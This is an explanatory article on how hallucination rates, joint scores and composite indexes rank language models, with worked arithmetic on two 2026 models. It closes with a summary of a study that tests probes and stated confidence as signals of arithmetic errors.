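Gemini 4 Argon has a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-6.2 Astra, but it also answers fewer questions correctly. Someone who reads only the accuracy column would choose GPT-6.2 Astra and miss its much higher hallucination rate.

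These hallucination rates measure how readily a model declines to answer, not how well it ranks its answers. Each model's result is one point on a risk-coverage curve, and the points are at very different coverages. Gemini 4 Argon attempted about half of the questions, while GPT-6.2 Astra attempted at least 83%. GPT-6.2 Astra could have answered only the half it was most certain about, but we can't tell from the hallucination rates whether those answers would have been more or less reliable than Gemini 4 Argon's.

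A model can even lower its hallucination rate without being able to recognise its own errors. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the older GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51% on an earlier version of the test, so it was wrong on about 19% of questions and declined 18%. Suppose it had also declined a random half of the questions it attempted. Its accuracy would have fallen to 31.5% and its wrong answers to 9.5%, for a hallucination rate of about 14%. That is slightly below Gemini 4 Argon's 15% on the same version of the test, yet its remaining answers would have been no more reliable than before. Reporting accuracy beside the rate would show that the lower rate came with half as many correct answers.

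The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. On the earlier version, Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% of questions correctly, got 7.5% wrong and declined 42.5%, which gave it a hallucination rate of 15%. If it learned the answers to enough of the declined questions to raise its accuracy to 70%, and still got 7.5% wrong, its hallucination rate would rise to 25%, because the denominator would include fewer declined questions.

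Artificial Analysis also publishes a joint score. On the earlier version, it was 42 for Gemini 4 Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra, which hides how different the models were. Up to rounding, these scores equal the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If $R$, $W$ and $D$ are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and declined questions, then

$$R - W = 1 - 2\left(W + \tfrac{1}{2}D\right)$$

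The joint score thus counts a declined question as half a wrong answer, which makes the two models almost equal. If a declined question counts as a tenth of a wrong answer, Gemini 4 Argon's total per hundred questions is equivalent to 11.8 wrong answers and GPT-6 Astra's to 20.7. Gemini 4 Argon has the lower total until a declined question counts as about 47% of a wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for a user who considers a declined question nearly as bad as a wrong answer.

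Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists separate weights for the two parts in the company's overall Intelligence Index, 10% for accuracy on the test and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero, so it earns 5 of the 15 available points, while a model that attempts every question and gets 40% right earns 4. Adding a second measure to a composite score can thus create a new bad incentive, which is a reason to show the parts separately. Artificial Analysis does this on the test's page, with separate charts for the joint score, accuracy and hallucination rate.

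The results also depend on the questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Gemini 4 Argon's published rate fell from 15% to 4% after the change, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same version of the question set.

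Gemini 4 Argon offers some support for the premise that developers respond to what others measure. It was five points less accurate on the earlier version than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but Artificial Analysis attributes part of its rise in the overall index to fewer hallucinations. An index based on accuracy alone would have shown the change as a decline. The scores don't show whether the index influenced Google's training decisions.

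### Internal error signals and stated confidence

Measuring ranking quality in a language model requires a confidence score for each answer. Researchers can get one by asking the model how confident it is or by looking for signs of error in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) tested both methods in five variants of small Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

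Goel and colleagues wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and created altered versions in which one intermediate result was wrong. A model given an altered version had to continue from the wrong result. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to tell altered versions from clean ones. The probe's AUROC was above 98% for every variant.

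The same probe could not predict whether the wrong result would make the final answer wrong. Its AUROC on that task was between 47% and 53%, about the same as guessing. The models' stated confidence was no better. Their ratings collapsed to two values at opposite ends of the scale, and high-rated answers were wrong about as often as low-rated ones, so rejecting the low-rated answers would have barely changed the error rate.

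The probe's results resemble those of an outlier detector that recognises unusual images but not wrong predictions. A developer would mislead users by advertising the probe's 98% AUROC as a measure of error detection, because the figure measures how well the probe detects errors in the input, not in the model's answers.

The AUROC of about 50% on final answers shows only that the probe could not tell which alterations would cause harm. It is not a failure AUROC for all right and wrong answers, because Goel and colleagues counted a failure only when the model solved the clean version of a problem and got the altered one wrong. This excludes problems that the model could not solve in either version, which could be many, since the four variants without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems. Goel and colleagues also trained the probe to find altered inputs, so a probe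 trained directly on wrong final answers might do better.

The result for stated confidence is more direct, since it compares the error rates of the answers themselves, but it covers only small models and arithmetic. Larger models may rate their answers more usefully. Researchers could test this without access to activations by using the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose. They could give a model the same questions with targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and record how many it attempts and how many of those it gets right. Each target would give one point on the model's risk-coverage curve, so researchers could compare models at similar coverages, which a single hallucination rate does not allow.
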